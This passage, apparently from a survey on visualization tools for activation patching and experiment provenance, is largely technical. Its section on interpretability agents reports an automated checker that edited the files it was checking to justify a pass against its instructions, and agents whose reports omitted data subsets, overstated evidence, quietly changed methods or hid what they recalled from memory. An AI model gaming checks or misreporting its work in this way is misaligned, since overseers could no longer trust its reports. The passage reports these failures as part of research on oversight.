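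In longer answers, an intervention may cause errors somewhere other than the word under study. *InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti et al., 2025) describes a visual tool that lets users replace part of an activation with the vector for a chosen word. In one example, a model asked to reverse 13843234 swapped two digits, writing 43234381 instead of 43234831. Injecting an "8" before the mistake put the digits in the right order, but the model then added an extra 3 at the end. Comparing only the corrected digits would have missed this new error.

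Bhalla and colleagues scored the changed text for coherence as well as for the intended concept. They found that interventions often made the text less coherent, and that asking for the concept in the prompt worked better. If a steering tool showed only whether "coffee" appeared, its users would not see any loss of coherence.

### Displaying the comparison

Gleicher, Albers and colleagues surveyed comparison tools in *Visual comparison for information visualization* (2011) and concluded that all the designs were built from three basic layouts. A tool can put the items side by side, overlay them in the same space, or calculate the relationship between them and draw that. *Comparative Layouts Revisited* (2020) reviewed 127 papers that used these layouts and found that researchers often used the terms for them inconsistently. The three layouts are still useful categories for comparing runs,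 because each makes different mistakes easier to notice.

**Side by side.** PatchLens shows the source and target prompts as two grids, with a row for each token and a column for each layer. Each cell contains the logit lens's top-ranked word. After a patch, a third grid below them shows the patched run. The inserted cell is blue, the colour of the source prompt. Cells that the patch didn't reach are pink, and later cells whose values changed are purple, as Lincroft and colleagues explain.

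The tool calculates part of the comparison and shows it with colours. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, the patch can affect only positions 5 to 10 in the layers after layer 20, or about 360 of the 800 cells. The user knows in advance that the rest are identical to the target run and can ignore them. Purple shows only that a cell changed, so the user has to look back and forth between grids to see how much it changed and whether it moved towards "Paris". Only 8 to 12 layers fit on the screen at once, so users of larger models also have to collapse or skip some layers.

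Showing one run at a time makes the comparison harder. Brunello and colleagues describe a user who inspects the new heat map after an injection and notices that "8" has become more probable. If the old heat map is no longer visible, the user is comparing the new one with a memory of the old one, an implicit target in Gleicher's terms.

Overlaying the two runs works well for a single outcome measure, but overlaying two grids of words would make both unreadable. A chart could have horizontal lines at 3 for the source run and −1 for the target run, and a curve showing the score after patching each layer in turn. The user could see the size of the original gap, how much of it each patch closes, and any patch that overshoots. A second curve for a control patch would show whether the effect was specific.

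**Calculated differences.** A heat map of normalized effects can fit a whole sweep into one picture, which neither of the other layouts can do, but it removes the information needed to interpret each effect. A value of 0.25 looks the same whether the patch carried some of the right information or damaged both answers, and a value of 3 may only mean that the source and target runs had almost equal scores. A tool can reduce these risks by showing the three original scores and each answer's probability when the user selects a cell. The colour scale also has to extend below 0 and above 1, so that patches that overshoot or push the model the wrong way don't look like ordinary successes and failures.

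## Keeping track of many experiments

One patch is easy to remember, but researchers rarely stop at one. Suppose someone has 50 pairs of prompts, each 12 tokens long, and a model with 80 layers. Patching every layer at every position for every pair takes

$$80 \times 12 \times 50 = 48{,}000$$

patched runs. Patching in the opposite direction as well would double the total.

A computer can handle this many runs. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) timed activation patching on a batch of 32 prompts with four programming libraries. Each library took about a third of a second on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. At that rate, 48,000 runs would take a little over eight minutes. The 70-billion-parameter version might need more than an hour, if the time grows in proportion to the model's size. But a person who spent five seconds on each result would need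 67 hours to read them all.

A heat map averages over the prompt pairs, which leaves a manageable 960 cells to read, but the average can hide differences between pairs. A normalized effect of 0.5 might mean that the patch moved every pair halfway, or that it worked fully on 25 pairs and had no effect on the other 25. To find out which, the user has to get from the cell back to the 50 runs it averages.

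An effect of 0.75 in a patching experiment means little without the prompts, location and outcome measure behind it, and how much weight it deserves also depends on how many other patches the researcher tried. With fixed data, by contrast, losing track of the analysis is mostly an inconvenience. If the reader of the election map forgets which filters they used, anyone can still check the claim about Texas against the vote counts. Publishing only the most striking of a hundred charts creates a problem similar to leaving out the other patches, but readers who have the data can draw the remaining charts. Keeping records is therefore part of analysing an experiment, and a task that a tool has to support.

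### What to store for one run

To repeat a patched run, another researcher needs at least the following information.

| Item | In the Eiffel Tower experiment | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with its exact weights | different weights produce different activations |
| Prompts | both texts, and how the model splits them into tokens | position 5 is "Tower" in one prompt and "um" in the other |
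| Location | residual stream, layer 20, position 5 | a patch elsewhere tests something else |
| Operation | replace the activation | adding to it could give a different answer |
| Value | the activation from the same place in the source run | another source prompt would carry other information |
| Strength | full replacement | steering and partial replacement need an amount |
| Outcome measure | score of "Paris" minus score of "Rome" | probabilities would give a different effect |
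| Random seed | not needed | it matters for sampled answers or randomly chosen controls |

A tool does not need to store the inserted activation, because it can recompute the activation from the source prompt and the location. Storing every residual-stream activation from all 48,000 runs would take about 755 gigabytes at two bytes per number, while the instructions for the whole sweep would fit on a page.

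### What visualization tools already record

The general taxonomies are more helpful here than with intervention itself. Brehmer and Munzner include a method called *record*, which means saving parts of a visualization as screenshots, bookmarks, parameter settings or interaction logs so that users can return to them. "Parameter settings" could cover the layer and position of a patch. But the definition concerns elements of a visualization, so a designer who followed it literally might save the heat map and its colour scale without the source prompt.

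Each of the four process tasks in Heer and Shneiderman's taxonomy has a use in managing experiments:

- **Record:** They recommend logging meaningful actions, such as sorting and filtering, in addition to mouse clicks. A PatchLens log should accordingly contain "patched layer 20, position 5" and not just the coordinates of a drag. Users can also save a series of actions as a macro and apply it to similar data, much as a researcher repeats a patch on new prompts.
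- **Annotate:** A circle drawn on a chart can lose its meaning when the chart changes, but a note attached to the underlying data stays with it. A comment about one patch should still be there when the user switches from a heat map to a line chart.
- **Share:** Tools should export control settings as well as pictures, so that a colleague can see the same view.
- **Guide:** Some tools lead analysts through the common steps of an analysis. An interpretability tool could suggest a control patch whenever a user finds a large effect.

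Designers have also built displays of the history itself. *Graphical Histories for Visualization* (Heer, Mackinlay and colleagues, 2008) describes one for Tableau, a commercial program for visualizing databases. It shows snapshots of earlier views in sequence, like a comic strip, and branches if the user goes back and tries something else. *World Lines* used a similar branching display for simulation runs.

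However, a history of views can't replace a history of experiments, because views and experiments don't correspond one to one. A sweep of 48,000 runs might appear as a single snapshot of a heat map. If the user then zooms in, sorts the rows and changes the colours, the history gains three snapshots and no new runs. Two snapshots can also look identical although the experiments differed, as when patches from "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Louvre is in" both produce "Paris".

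Undo can also leave the record of the search incomplete. Undoing a filter restores the previous display, and nothing is lost if the software keeps no record of the filter. Undoing a patch might restore the previous display too, but the researcher has learned something from the run, so the software needs to keep a record of it.

Unlike a list of runs, a history of views records what the researcher looked at and when. It could show, for example, that someone switched from score differences to probabilities only after seeing a disappointing result. It is probably best to keep both and link them.

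### Two systems for tracking provenance

*Trrack* (Cutler, Gadhave and Lex) presents a library that adds history to web-based visualizations. Each recorded action creates a node in a branching graph. If the user undoes several steps and tries something new, the old branch remains, whereas the basic undo functions in other libraries discard it. Users can attach notes to a node, jump to it, or send a colleague a link to it. To save space, Trrack usually stores only the differences between a node and the last one stored in full.

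Developers decide which actions Trrack records and must define a "state" that fully describes their application. For an interpretability tool, that state could hold every item in the table above. Jumping to a node would then restore the settings of an old patch, but the developer would still have to store the patch's result or arrange for the model to run again. If the state included only what affects the display, Trrack would restore the heat map but not the settings needed to reproduce it.

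VisTrails, a system from the University of Utah, comes closer to recording experiments. Callahan, Freire and colleagues illustrate the need for it in *Managing the Evolution of Dataflows with VisTrails* with the example of Antonio Baptista, who led a project simulating the Columbia River estuary. To make a figure for a talk, Baptista emailed staff to ask which simulation runs had finished, then pasted the images into PowerPoint. Various people had written the scripts that produced the images, and often only a script's creator could find and run it. The caption and legends were usually the only record of where a figure came from.

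VisTrails stores the steps that produce a visualization as a workflow, which can include running a simulation script. It then records every change to the workflow in a tree. A version $v_t$ is the result of applying a series of changes $x_1$ to $x_n$ to an empty workflow $\varnothing$:

$$v_t = x_n \circ x_{n-1} \circ \dots \circ x_1 \circ \varnothing$$

A change might add a step, remove one or alter a parameter. Because the system stores all the steps and parameters, it can rerun an old version or use it as a template with new values. VisTrails' *Parameter Exploration* shows a small sweep of this kind, with medical images at different settings side by side. The software can also compare two versions. According to the University of Utah's SCI Institute, it colours steps found only in one version orange, steps found only in the other blue, and steps with altered parameters light grey.

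This would suit patching well. Moving a patch from layer 20 to layer 21 would be a parameter change, and the comparison would show that nothing else differed. But the tree contains only versions of a workflow. VisTrails records runs in a separate log, and users choose how much to save because logging everything may be impractical. Depending on that choice, the unsuccessful runs in a sweep could go unrecorded.

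### Writing an experiment to run later

Interpretability researchers have their own way to store a recipe, a programming library called NNsight that lets them describe an intervention before the model runs. They name a prompt and write ordinary code to read, replace or save values inside the model, as if those values already existed. The software carries out the instructions when the computation reaches each location. In November 2026, the documentation opens with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and its example sets the output of GPT-2's first layer to zero.

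In the 2024 design, NNsight turned these instructions into an "intervention graph", which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues define as a set of additions to the model's own graph of operations. Each intervention has the form

$$I = \{C', \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{S}\}$$

where $C'$ is the researcher's extra computation, the getters $\mathcal{G}$ carry values from the model into it, and the setters $\mathcal{S}$ carry values back into the model. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, a getter would read the activation at layer 20, position 5 of the source run, and a setter would write it into the target run. The combined graph can't contain a loop. Within a single run, for example, a researcher can't use a value from layer 30 to change layer 20, because layer 30 depends on layer 20.

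The paper gives a three-line code example that sets three neurons in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B to 10 on the prompt "The truth is the", after which the model produces "lie" instead of "truth". Those lines, with the few that define the model, prompt and neurons, contain most of what another person needs to repeat the intervention. NNsight can save the graph as a structured text file, which researchers can keep under version control or send to another computer.

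That computer can belong to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service with funding from the US National Science Foundation. NDIF keeps large models loaded and runs many researchers' experiments on the same copy, without letting any experiment permanently alter it. PatchLens uses NDIF. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested NDIF with models of up to 66 billion parameters. When researchers used their own share of a computing cluster, loading time grew almost in proportion to model size. NDIF removed this wait and added a roughly constant communication delay. For models of 3 billion parameters or more, patching was also faster on NDIF.

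A shared service also makes experiments easier to repeat. A second team checking a result on a very large model can send the same instructions to the same model, provided that the model's weights are public and the service still hosts that version. Without the service, the team may have to rebuild the first team's whole computing setup.

A short loop over layers, positions and prompts can describe all 48,000 runs in a sweep, but the code is the same whether the sweep finished, crashed at layer 31 or never started. The code also doesn't record why the researcher wanted the sweep or what they expected to find. To keep this information, a tool needs a log of plans and outcomes alongside the code.

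### The runs that don't reach the figure

The 50 prompt pairs are only a sample of those the researcher could have used, so each average depends partly on which pairs were chosen. If none of the 960 locations had a real average effect, testing each one at the usual 5% threshold would still produce about 48 false positives. Because neighbouring layers have similar activations, these false positives would tend to form clusters that look like a meaningful pattern.

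A figure that shows only the most striking location can be accurate about that location and still mislead readers about the evidence. The full heat map helps because it shows the other 959 cells, but readers still can't see whether the researcher tried four outcome measures or switched models after the first one gave no result.

A log can fill in what the figure omits. This invented example continues the Eiffel Tower investigation:

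| Run | When the researcher planned it | Status | Normalized effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch layer 20, position 5 | before the sweep | finished | 0.75 |
| Same patch from a Brandenburg Gate prompt | before the sweep | finished | 0.05 |
| Patch layer 35, position 9 | after seeing the sweep | finished | 0.60 |
| Reverse patch at layer 20 | before the sweep | crashed | unknown |
| Same patch with 50 new prompt pairs | before the sweep | not started | unknown |

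A reader can now judge how far to trust each result. The control supports the first patch. The researcher picked layer 35 because its result stood out, so that finding needs a test on new prompts. The reverse patch crashed, so it provides no evidence about whether the activation is necessary, but a tool that displayed missing results as zeros would make the activation look unnecessary. The researcher planned to repeat the experiment on new prompts but hasn't done so.

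Such a log works only if it is complete. A service that receives every request could create one automatically, but it would miss anything the researcher ran on another machine. A log also can't make up for a poor outcome measure or a badly chosen control.

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a written report can leave out. The study examined 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and ten by people, using MechEvalAgent, an automated checker that runs the code as well as reading the report. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one check of whether the claims, evidence and stated goals were consistent with one another.

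Many of the failures came from missing software packages or errors in loading a model, so these figures don't mean that 90% of the findings were wrong. Even repetitive code counted against a project, and the checker recorded a failure if any of its three runs on a project found one.

Some individual cases are more worrying. One agent reported a correlation of 0.66 for its explanation of how a model predicts acronyms, but the checker got 0.72. The agent had used only the first 20 examples, which its report didn't mention. This made its result look worse, so it was hardly cherry-picking, but readers couldn't have known about it. Another agent wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" a proposed circuit, although the circuit had retained −4.2% of the model's performance. In a third project, ablating the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components, which contradicted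 the claim that the circuit was important.

Records of failures can also clear a researcher of suspicion. A human reviewer criticized one agent for switching to GPT-2 Medium without justification. But the code would switch models only if the first one failed to load.

### When an agent chooses the runs

A person who designs an experiment can try to remember the reasons for it, but when an AI agent designs it, the log may be the only way to find out what they were. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a language model from 2025. They gave it the components of six circuits that human researchers had already studied and asked it to work out what each component does. In each round, the agent reviewed the latest results, wrote down three to five hypotheses, and chose its next experiments with a reason for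 each. Its tools included the logit lens, attention patterns and activation patching.

Over the study, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 calls over 4.5 rounds per analysis of a component. It also wrote new prompts, such as a sentence about a company sending a proposal to a client, which it used to test whether one attention head responded only to people.

Haklay and colleagues first judged the agent by comparing its final descriptions with those of human experts. It did fairly well, but no better overall than a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and wrote its answer in one pass. They point out that this comparison ignores how each system reached its answer, although only the agent could test a hypothesis and revise it.

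Correct answers were also weak evidence that the experiments had worked. When the researchers asked Claude directly about the circuit for the task with John and Mary, it listed the heads and their functions from memory, but during the analysis it never said that it recognized the task. To test whether Claude was using the experiments, the researchers mixed the results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy barely changed at low levels of noise but fell substantially when shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture. This suggests that Claude relied at least partly on the evidence, though it may have used memory too.

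The human descriptions were not always reliable either. Earlier work had labelled one head in the model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. On 150 new examples, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. Logging the examples where a label fails would make such problems easier to notice.

Bai and colleagues propose a standard set of records for this kind of research: a plan, the code and data, a walkthrough of the code, and a final report. When an agent does the work, they also want the instructions people gave it and a record of what it did. Comparing the plan with the code can reveal whether an agent quietly replaced one method with another that gave better results. In their sample, the plan and the code didn't match in 23% of projects.

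MechEvalAgent agreed with human reviewers on more than 80% of judgements when it could run a project's code, but on only about 45% when it could not run the code or could read only the report. It found 67 of the 87 problems that the reviewers identified, and 51 that they had missed. The reviewers took 2.2 hours per project on average, while MechEvalAgent usually took under 30 minutes for an agent's project and about an hour for a person's. The agreement figures come from a small test in which three of the paper's authors served as the reviewers and only one of them assessed each project.

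Reviewers also need to compare an agent's stated reasons with its tool calls and their results, because its account can leave out something important, as Claude's did when it didn't mention recognizing the circuit. As logs grow, users also need a way to find the runs that matter to them. In a workshop held before PatchLens was designed, one participant had already produced more graphs than they could read. A log of 6,382 calls needs filters for hypothesis, component and outcome, and a way to open the experiment behind any claim in the final report.

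The log also has to be protected from edits by the agent. In early tests, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was checking to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and used version control to detect any further changes.

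## Describing a patching experiment in existing and extended task terms

A log can record every setting of an experiment if its designer already knows what to include. A designer who is still working out the users' tasks needs a vocabulary for them, and Brehmer and Munzner's typology is the most useful of the general taxonomies. This section examines how much of the Eiffel Tower experiment the typology's terms can describe.

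### The experiment as a chain of tasks

Brehmer and Munzner's method of linking tasks by input and output also works for a user who wants to know where a language model stores a landmark's location, although they don't discuss neural networks.

Their terms for searching depend on what the user knows beforehand. A user looking for a certain kind of item *explores* when they don't know where it might be and *browses* when they do. A PatchLens user who scans the source grid for any mention of France or Paris is exploring. Once the row for "Tower" looks promising, the user browses that row for a layer to patch.

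| Step | Why | How | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore the layers | discover, explore, identify | encode, navigate, select | logit lens words for both prompts | a promising row, "Tower" |
| Choose a location | discover, browse, identify | select | that row | layer 20, position 5 |
| Produce a patched run | produce | derive | source activation, target prompt, model | new activations and predictions |
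| Compare | discover, lookup, compare | encode, select | predictions from the target and patched runs | "Rome" has become "Paris" |
| Record | produce | record, annotate | the result and the user's conclusion | a saved note |

Only the patched run is hard to classify, and there is a good case for calling it *derive*. Brehmer and Munzner don't limit how complicated the computation behind derived data can be, and their examples include the algorithm that lays out the documents in Overview. A language model is a set of stored numbers and a fixed procedure for using them, so if the designer lists the model's weights among the inputs, the patched run is new data computed from existing data.

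*Produce* fits too, and Brehmer and Munzner expect some of its results to be used outside the visualization. A user might label clusters of points and later use the labels to build a predictive model. Brehmer and Munzner also let designers decide what a task operates on, so their rules allow a chain of tasks with a language model in the middle.

### What the chain leaves out

A second, hypothetical tool stores the activations from both runs but never runs the model's layers. The user drags the "Tower" cell at layer 20 onto the other grid, just as in PatchLens. The software copies the numbers into the new cell and applies the logit lens to them. That cell now shows "France", but no other cell changes, and the final prediction is still "Rome".

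This copying would have the same description as the patch. In both cases, the user *produces* a new grid, the method is *derive*, and the input includes an activation from the source run. Even listing the model as an input would not distinguish the two tools, because the logit lens uses the model's scoring step too. A programmer given only the task description could build either one.

The same problem affects whole heat maps. A sweep of real patches and a set of estimates from attribution patching would both be described as *produce* and *derive*, with two runs as input and 800 effects as output. Yet Zhang and Wang found that the two methods can rank the same attention head very differently.

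The chain also doesn't specify what stayed the same, so "new activations and predictions" could come from a run in which the user had changed the prompt as well as the activation. It doesn't mark the target run as the baseline either, because the targets of *compare* have equal status, as in a comparison of Texas and California. A user who compared the patched run with the source run would find "Paris" in both and might conclude that the patch had done nothing.

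Finally, the chain doesn't specify which conclusions the result supports. *Discover* applies both to reading an activation and to patching it. The note saved in the last step could read "patching layer 20 changed the answer for these two prompts" or "layer 20 is where the model stores locations". The experiment supports only the first claim, but both are valid outputs of the chain.

A designer who understands patching could write all these facts into the input and output boxes, which accept any text. But the designer would have to know to include them, and a less experienced designer would get no hint that anything was missing.

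### A task list made for machine learning

A more specialized vocabulary might work better. In *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning*, Wang, Liu and Zhang (2023) reviewed 143 papers on visualization tools for machine learning, published from 2016 to 2022. They found most existing task taxonomies too general, so they collected the verbs from each paper's list of requirements and merged similar ones into six tasks: present, explore, compare, assess, generate and improve data.

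*Generate*, the most promising term by name, means adding new examples to a data set, often to see how a model responds to them. In the What-If Tool, for instance, a user can raise a person's recorded capital gains and feed the altered record back to the model. This is closer to editing a prompt than to patching. *Improve* means correcting or selecting training data. Wang and colleagues deliberately left out changes to the model itself, such as pruning its architecture.

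Their account of *compare* comes closer. One kind of comparison looks at the same example before and after the user either changes the data and keeps the model fixed, or changes the model and keeps the data fixed. In a patching experiment, both the prompt and the weights stay fixed, so a patch fits the first case only if "data" includes the activations.

Wang and colleagues seem to use "modifying data" broadly enough to include changing a network's internal values. One example in their survey is SCANViz, a tool for a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. The user changes one number, has the network rebuild the image, and looks for differences. Changing number 20 mainly altered the colour of the floor. This is an intervention, since the user alters an internal value and the rest of the network computes the result, but Wang and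 colleagues describe it as modifying data.

The tool DeepVID also changes such numbers and turns them back into images, in this case of digits halfway between a 4 and a 9. Wang and colleagues classify it under *generate* because its users need the new images to test a different network. Their terms describe well what a user does with the new data, but they don't distinguish data produced by an intervention from other new data.

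### Adding "intervene" beside "derive"

The smallest fix to Brehmer and Munzner's typology would be to add one method, *intervene*, to those that introduce new elements, such as *derive* and *import*. The patching step would then be classified as *produce* by means of *intervene*, and the tool that only copies activations would still be classified as *derive*.

Brehmer and Munzner distinguish transforming data from transforming a visualization, and they call this distinction central to their definition of *derive*. They criticize a 1998 framework by Chi and Riedl for treating clustering and similar methods as transformations of a visualization, when these methods transform the data. Separating a change to the data from a change to the process that generates it would extend the same reasoning.

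Researchers in interpretability already make that separation. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) puts visualization tools in a group of techniques that observe activations without altering them, and activation patching in a group called causal intervention. Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *MURANO*, present software that divides experiments into five kinds of operation: load, record, attribute, intervene and evaluate. (Their "record" means capturing activations, whereas Brehmer and Munzner's means saving part of a visualization, so a designer who used both vocabularies would have to watch for the difference.)

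*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) proposes three ways for people to work with a network's internals. *Inspecting* means reading them without altering them, *steering* means adjusting behaviour, usually along a continuous scale, and *editing* means making a targeted change such as an ablation. A patch would probably count as an edit. The paper classifies 11 existing tools, seven of which let the user steer or edit.

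A new verb such as *intervene* makes clear that the model has to run again, but little more. Bayat Makou and colleagues used their software to repeat earlier work on the task with John and Mary, in which three attention heads in GPT-2 small help the model give the correct name. When they replaced one head's output at a time with its output from a corrupted prompt, the correct name's lead fell most for these three heads. But when they replaced all three heads' outputs with their averages, the lead barely changed, from 3.484 to 3.520, possibly because backup heads compensated. *Intervene* would describe both experiments equally well, although only the first makes the heads look important.

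The new method would also need a clear purpose. Brehmer and Munzner complain that earlier lists didn't make clear whether *derive* was an end or a means. *Intervene* has the same ambiguity. Someone who patches an activation to explain why a model answers "Paris" wants information, while someone who suppresses a feature to get better answers wants the changed behaviour. Listing *intervene* as a method allows for both purposes, but the typology has no obvious "why" for changing behaviour. *Produce* is the nearest, and Huang and colleagues have a separate purpose called *control*.

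### Treating the model and its runs as objects

A different repair leaves the verbs alone and makes the "what" more precise. Parameter space analysis already treats the model as an object in its own right, and a designer could do the same here by listing the model $f$, the prompts $x$ and the runs $R$ as separate objects, and requiring every run to state how it came about:

$$R_{\text{target}} = \text{run}(f,\ x_{\text{target}})$$

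$$R_{\text{patched}} = \text{run}\big(f,\ x_{\text{target}},\ h_{20}^{5} \leftarrow h_{20}^{5}(R_{\text{source}})\big)$$

The second line differs from the first only in its last entry, which means that the activation at layer 20, position 5 comes from the source run. The two lines show that the model and prompt stayed fixed, and that the target run is the baseline because it is the same run without the change. The tool that only copies activations could not produce an object like $R_{\text{patched}}$, because it would only output a table calculated from two existing runs.

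This repair separates the two tools without adding a verb, and Brehmer and Munzner's rules already permit it. It would also make some design decisions easier. A tool could draw each patched run as a branch from its target run, as *World Lines* does for flood simulations, and could label a comparison as an effect only if the two runs differed in just one way.

The software by Bayat Makou and colleagues comes close to this. Each step lists the named results it needs and those it will produce, much like a task in Brehmer and Munzner's chain, and the software checks that the inputs exist before running the step. For patching, the researcher supplies one batch of prompts to run and another to take activations from. Components have standard addresses, so a later step can use the locations that an earlier one selected. But if two steps give their results the same name, the software warns the user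 and replaces the earlier result with the later one. A researcher who missed the warning could overwrite the baseline with the patched run. Giving every run its own identity would prevent this.

The main drawback is that the objects are specific to a particular kind of model. "Layer 20, position 5" makes sense for a transformer, but other networks may have no equivalent location. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the things a user can act on in their own scheme (activations, components, circuits and parameters) come largely from transformers. They see no counterpart to a circuit in diffusion models, a type of network often used to generate images. Descriptions also get longer, and even a complete description of how a run was produced doesn't explain why anyone wanted it.

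### Making the whole experiment one task

Lincroft and colleagues point out that an intervention is only part of an experiment. Before patching, the user has to turn a question into two nearly identical prompts with different answers, each a single predictable token. Even a stray space at the end of a prompt can change which token the model produces. Afterwards, the user has to work out what the result means for the original question and what to try next.

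The largest repair would therefore treat the whole experiment as one task with four parts. For the running example, with invented scores, they would be:

- **Hypothesis:** the activation at layer 20, position 5 carries the landmark's location, and later layers use it to choose a city.
- **Change:** replace this activation in the Colosseum run with the one from the Eiffel Tower run.
- **Control:** make the same replacement using a prompt about the Brandenburg Gate.
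- **Outcome:** the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome" rises from −1 to 2 with the patch, but only to −0.8 with the control.

This description limits the conclusion to what the user tested. For this pair of prompts, the activation was enough to change the answer to "Paris", and an activation from another landmark was not.

It would also help when a patch has no effect. Lincroft and colleagues note that a researcher can learn from such a result, but a beginner can't tell it apart from a bad prompt or a broken tool. A designer who started from the four parts would have a reason to check that the two original prompts give different answers, and to show a successful patch alongside the failed one.

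PatchLens already includes some of this. Its guided activities can specify a task, the concept it demonstrates, the prompts, and the layer and position to patch. Activity writers check in advance that each experiment gives a readable result. But the workspace has room for only two prompts and one patched run. The user would have to replace the Eiffel Tower prompt to run the Brandenburg Gate control, so the two patched runs could not appear side by side.

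Two published workflows resemble this repair but have no control. *From Attribution to Action* describes four steps for investigating an image classifier: predict, review, hypothesize and test. The software first makes a prediction and estimates how much each internal component contributed to it. The user reviews the components with the largest contributions, forms a hypothesis about one of them, and tests it by changing the component's activation $a$ to

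$$a' = a(1 + m)$$

where $m$ runs from −1 (switched off) through 0 (unchanged) to 1 (doubled). In one example, a medical model misclassified a photo of a melanoma because someone had added the word "regular" to the image. The component with the largest contribution responded to text, and switching it off corrected the diagnosis.

The same four steps fit the Eiffel Tower experiment quite well. The user sees the prediction "Rome", reviews the activations, suspects layer 20 and tests it with a patch. But the last step doesn't include a source run, because the user only turns an existing component up or down. It also doesn't include a check of whether switching off some other component of similar strength would have changed the diagnosis too.

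*ConceptViz*, a visualization paper, already lists intervention as a separate task. It gives six tasks for a tool that explores the features inside language models. In the first four, the user refines a search for a concept, chooses which part of the model to search, views the features as a map, and reads examples of text that activate them. In the fifth, the user sees how a feature responds to their own text, which requires a new run but no intervention. In the sixth, the user verifies a causal relationship by changing the strength of a feature and comparing the outputs.

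In one example, a ConceptViz user finds a feature that seems to represent plants and steers it while the model continues a sentence about walking into the most beautiful garden in the world. Stronger steering adds more plants to the text, and suppressing the feature shifts the text towards surroundings and emotions. This is reasonable evidence that the feature has an effect. But the garden prompt already makes the model likely to write about plants, so steering an unrelated feature by the same amount would help to show whether the effect is specific to this feature. The sixth task gives a designer no reason to offer that comparison.

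One drawback of describing whole experiments is that real work is less orderly. A user who drags cells around to see what happens may not have a hypothesis yet. Brehmer and Munzner chose not to impose a fixed order on tasks, partly because studies had found that people using visualizations don't follow the neat cycles in earlier models. A tool that required a hypothesis before every patch would probably collect many meaningless hypotheses. The four parts could also describe a chemistry experiment, so they give a designer little guidance about what to draw.

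### Judging the repairs

Yi and colleagues judged their own list by three criteria from Beaudouin-Lafon, a researcher in human-computer interaction. Descriptive power is the ability to describe a wide range of existing interfaces, evaluative power is the ability to help designers choose between alternatives, and generative power is the ability to help them create new designs. Yi and colleagues thought none of the earlier taxonomies they reviewed had all three.

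The table applies the first criterion to the Eiffel Tower experiment, assuming that the four-part version names the runs involved.

| Is this in the description? | Original chain | With *intervene* | With runs as objects | As a whole experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model ran again | no | yes | yes | yes |
| What stayed fixed | no | no | yes | yes |
| Which run is the baseline | no | no | yes | yes |
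| The control | no | no | no | yes |
| What the result supports | no | partly | partly | yes |

Evaluative power depends on the designs being compared. *Intervene* is enough to distinguish PatchLens from the tool that only copies activations. It would not distinguish a tool that keeps the original run on screen from one that replaces it with the patched run. Treating runs as objects would reveal that difference, because the second tool hides the baseline. Only the four-part description would favour a version of PatchLens with room for a control.

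The scheme by Huang and colleagues could also separate reading from intervening, but it has no category for the baseline. They do notice when a tool has one. For example, they list auditing among the purposes of Assistant Axis partly because it shows a chatbot's replies with and without a limit on certain activations. But another designer using the same categories could easily overlook the baseline.

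Generative power is the hardest to judge because hardly anyone has tested it. Brehmer and Munzner had directly validated only the descriptive power of their typology when they published it, and Yi and colleagues claimed little more for their list than a common vocabulary for thinking about users' intentions. Huang and colleagues made the most concrete attempt by combining their categories to imagine new applications, including one for checking a hiring model for bias. A reviewer would compare two résumés that differ in only one suspicious detail, such as the name of an institution, and swap concepts between the model's two runs to see if the assessment changed. The system would also record the interventions and alternative explanations.

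This is a good design for a patching experiment, though no one has built it. None of the categories that led to it, such as *inspect*, *edit* and *auditing*, requires matched résumés or a record of alternatives, so these features presumably came from the researchers' knowledge of how to run experiments. A designer without that knowledge would be more likely to think of these features if the vocabulary included runs and controls.

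Treating runs as objects may be the most useful repair for generating designs, because runs translate easily into controls. *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (2026) finds that visual tools can show users what is wrong with a model but often give them no way to fix it. It recommends "action templates", such as a command to change the learning-rate schedule to a value the user fills in. The formula for a patched run is already such a template, and a designer can provide a control for each of its blanks: the model, the prompt, the location and the source run.

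### A catalogue that keeps growing

Every repair makes the vocabulary larger, and fields other than interpretability also have a claim to new terms. Researchers who study input visualizations could ask for a method of data entry, and engineers who visualize simulations already have "ensemble growing". Brossier and colleagues added data retrieval for language-model assistants. Brehmer and Munzner drew on a list by Mullins and Treu (1993) that has more than 150 elements, and they left out its lowest level of detail. A designer is unlikely to search a list that long for the term they need.

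Adapting an existing list is also slow. In *Intents, Techniques, and Components*, Song, Gopinath and Liu (2024) wanted to describe the work of people who build interactive charts. They tried to apply the categories of Yi and colleagues, Heer and Shneiderman, and Brehmer and Munzner to 592 units of interaction in 47 published visualizations. At first, they could spend an hour discussing a single complex example because they interpreted the categories differently. They eventually revised the categories and added a new layer for what the builder, rather than the user, wants to achieve. The result suits their purpose better, but other designers now have another set of terms to learn.

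One way to limit the growth is to add a single broad method to the general typology and leave the details to specialists. *Intervene* may be too narrow, because it excludes edits to the prompt or the weights. A method called *re-run* could cover these edits as well as patches, smog forecasts with lower emissions, and flood simulations with a new barrier, as long as the designer had to state what changed and which earlier run was the baseline. Interpretability researchers could keep their own list of objects, such as layers, heads and activations. Brehmer and Munzner encourage such specialized lists and cite existing ones for graphs and for data over time.

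A designer who read only the broader term, "re-run", would know that the tool needs access to a working model, but not whether users need to change its prompt, its weights or a value partway through the computation. Those three changes require quite different controls, so every description would have to state what changed.

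## What happened when people were given intervention controls

Few researchers have studied people using intervention controls. Brunello and colleagues, for example, use worked examples to demonstrate their tool for injecting words into a model, and report no user study. The existing studies are recent, and those of tools for inspecting neural networks are small. Larger experiments have used models whose internal values already have names, which makes the user's job easier.

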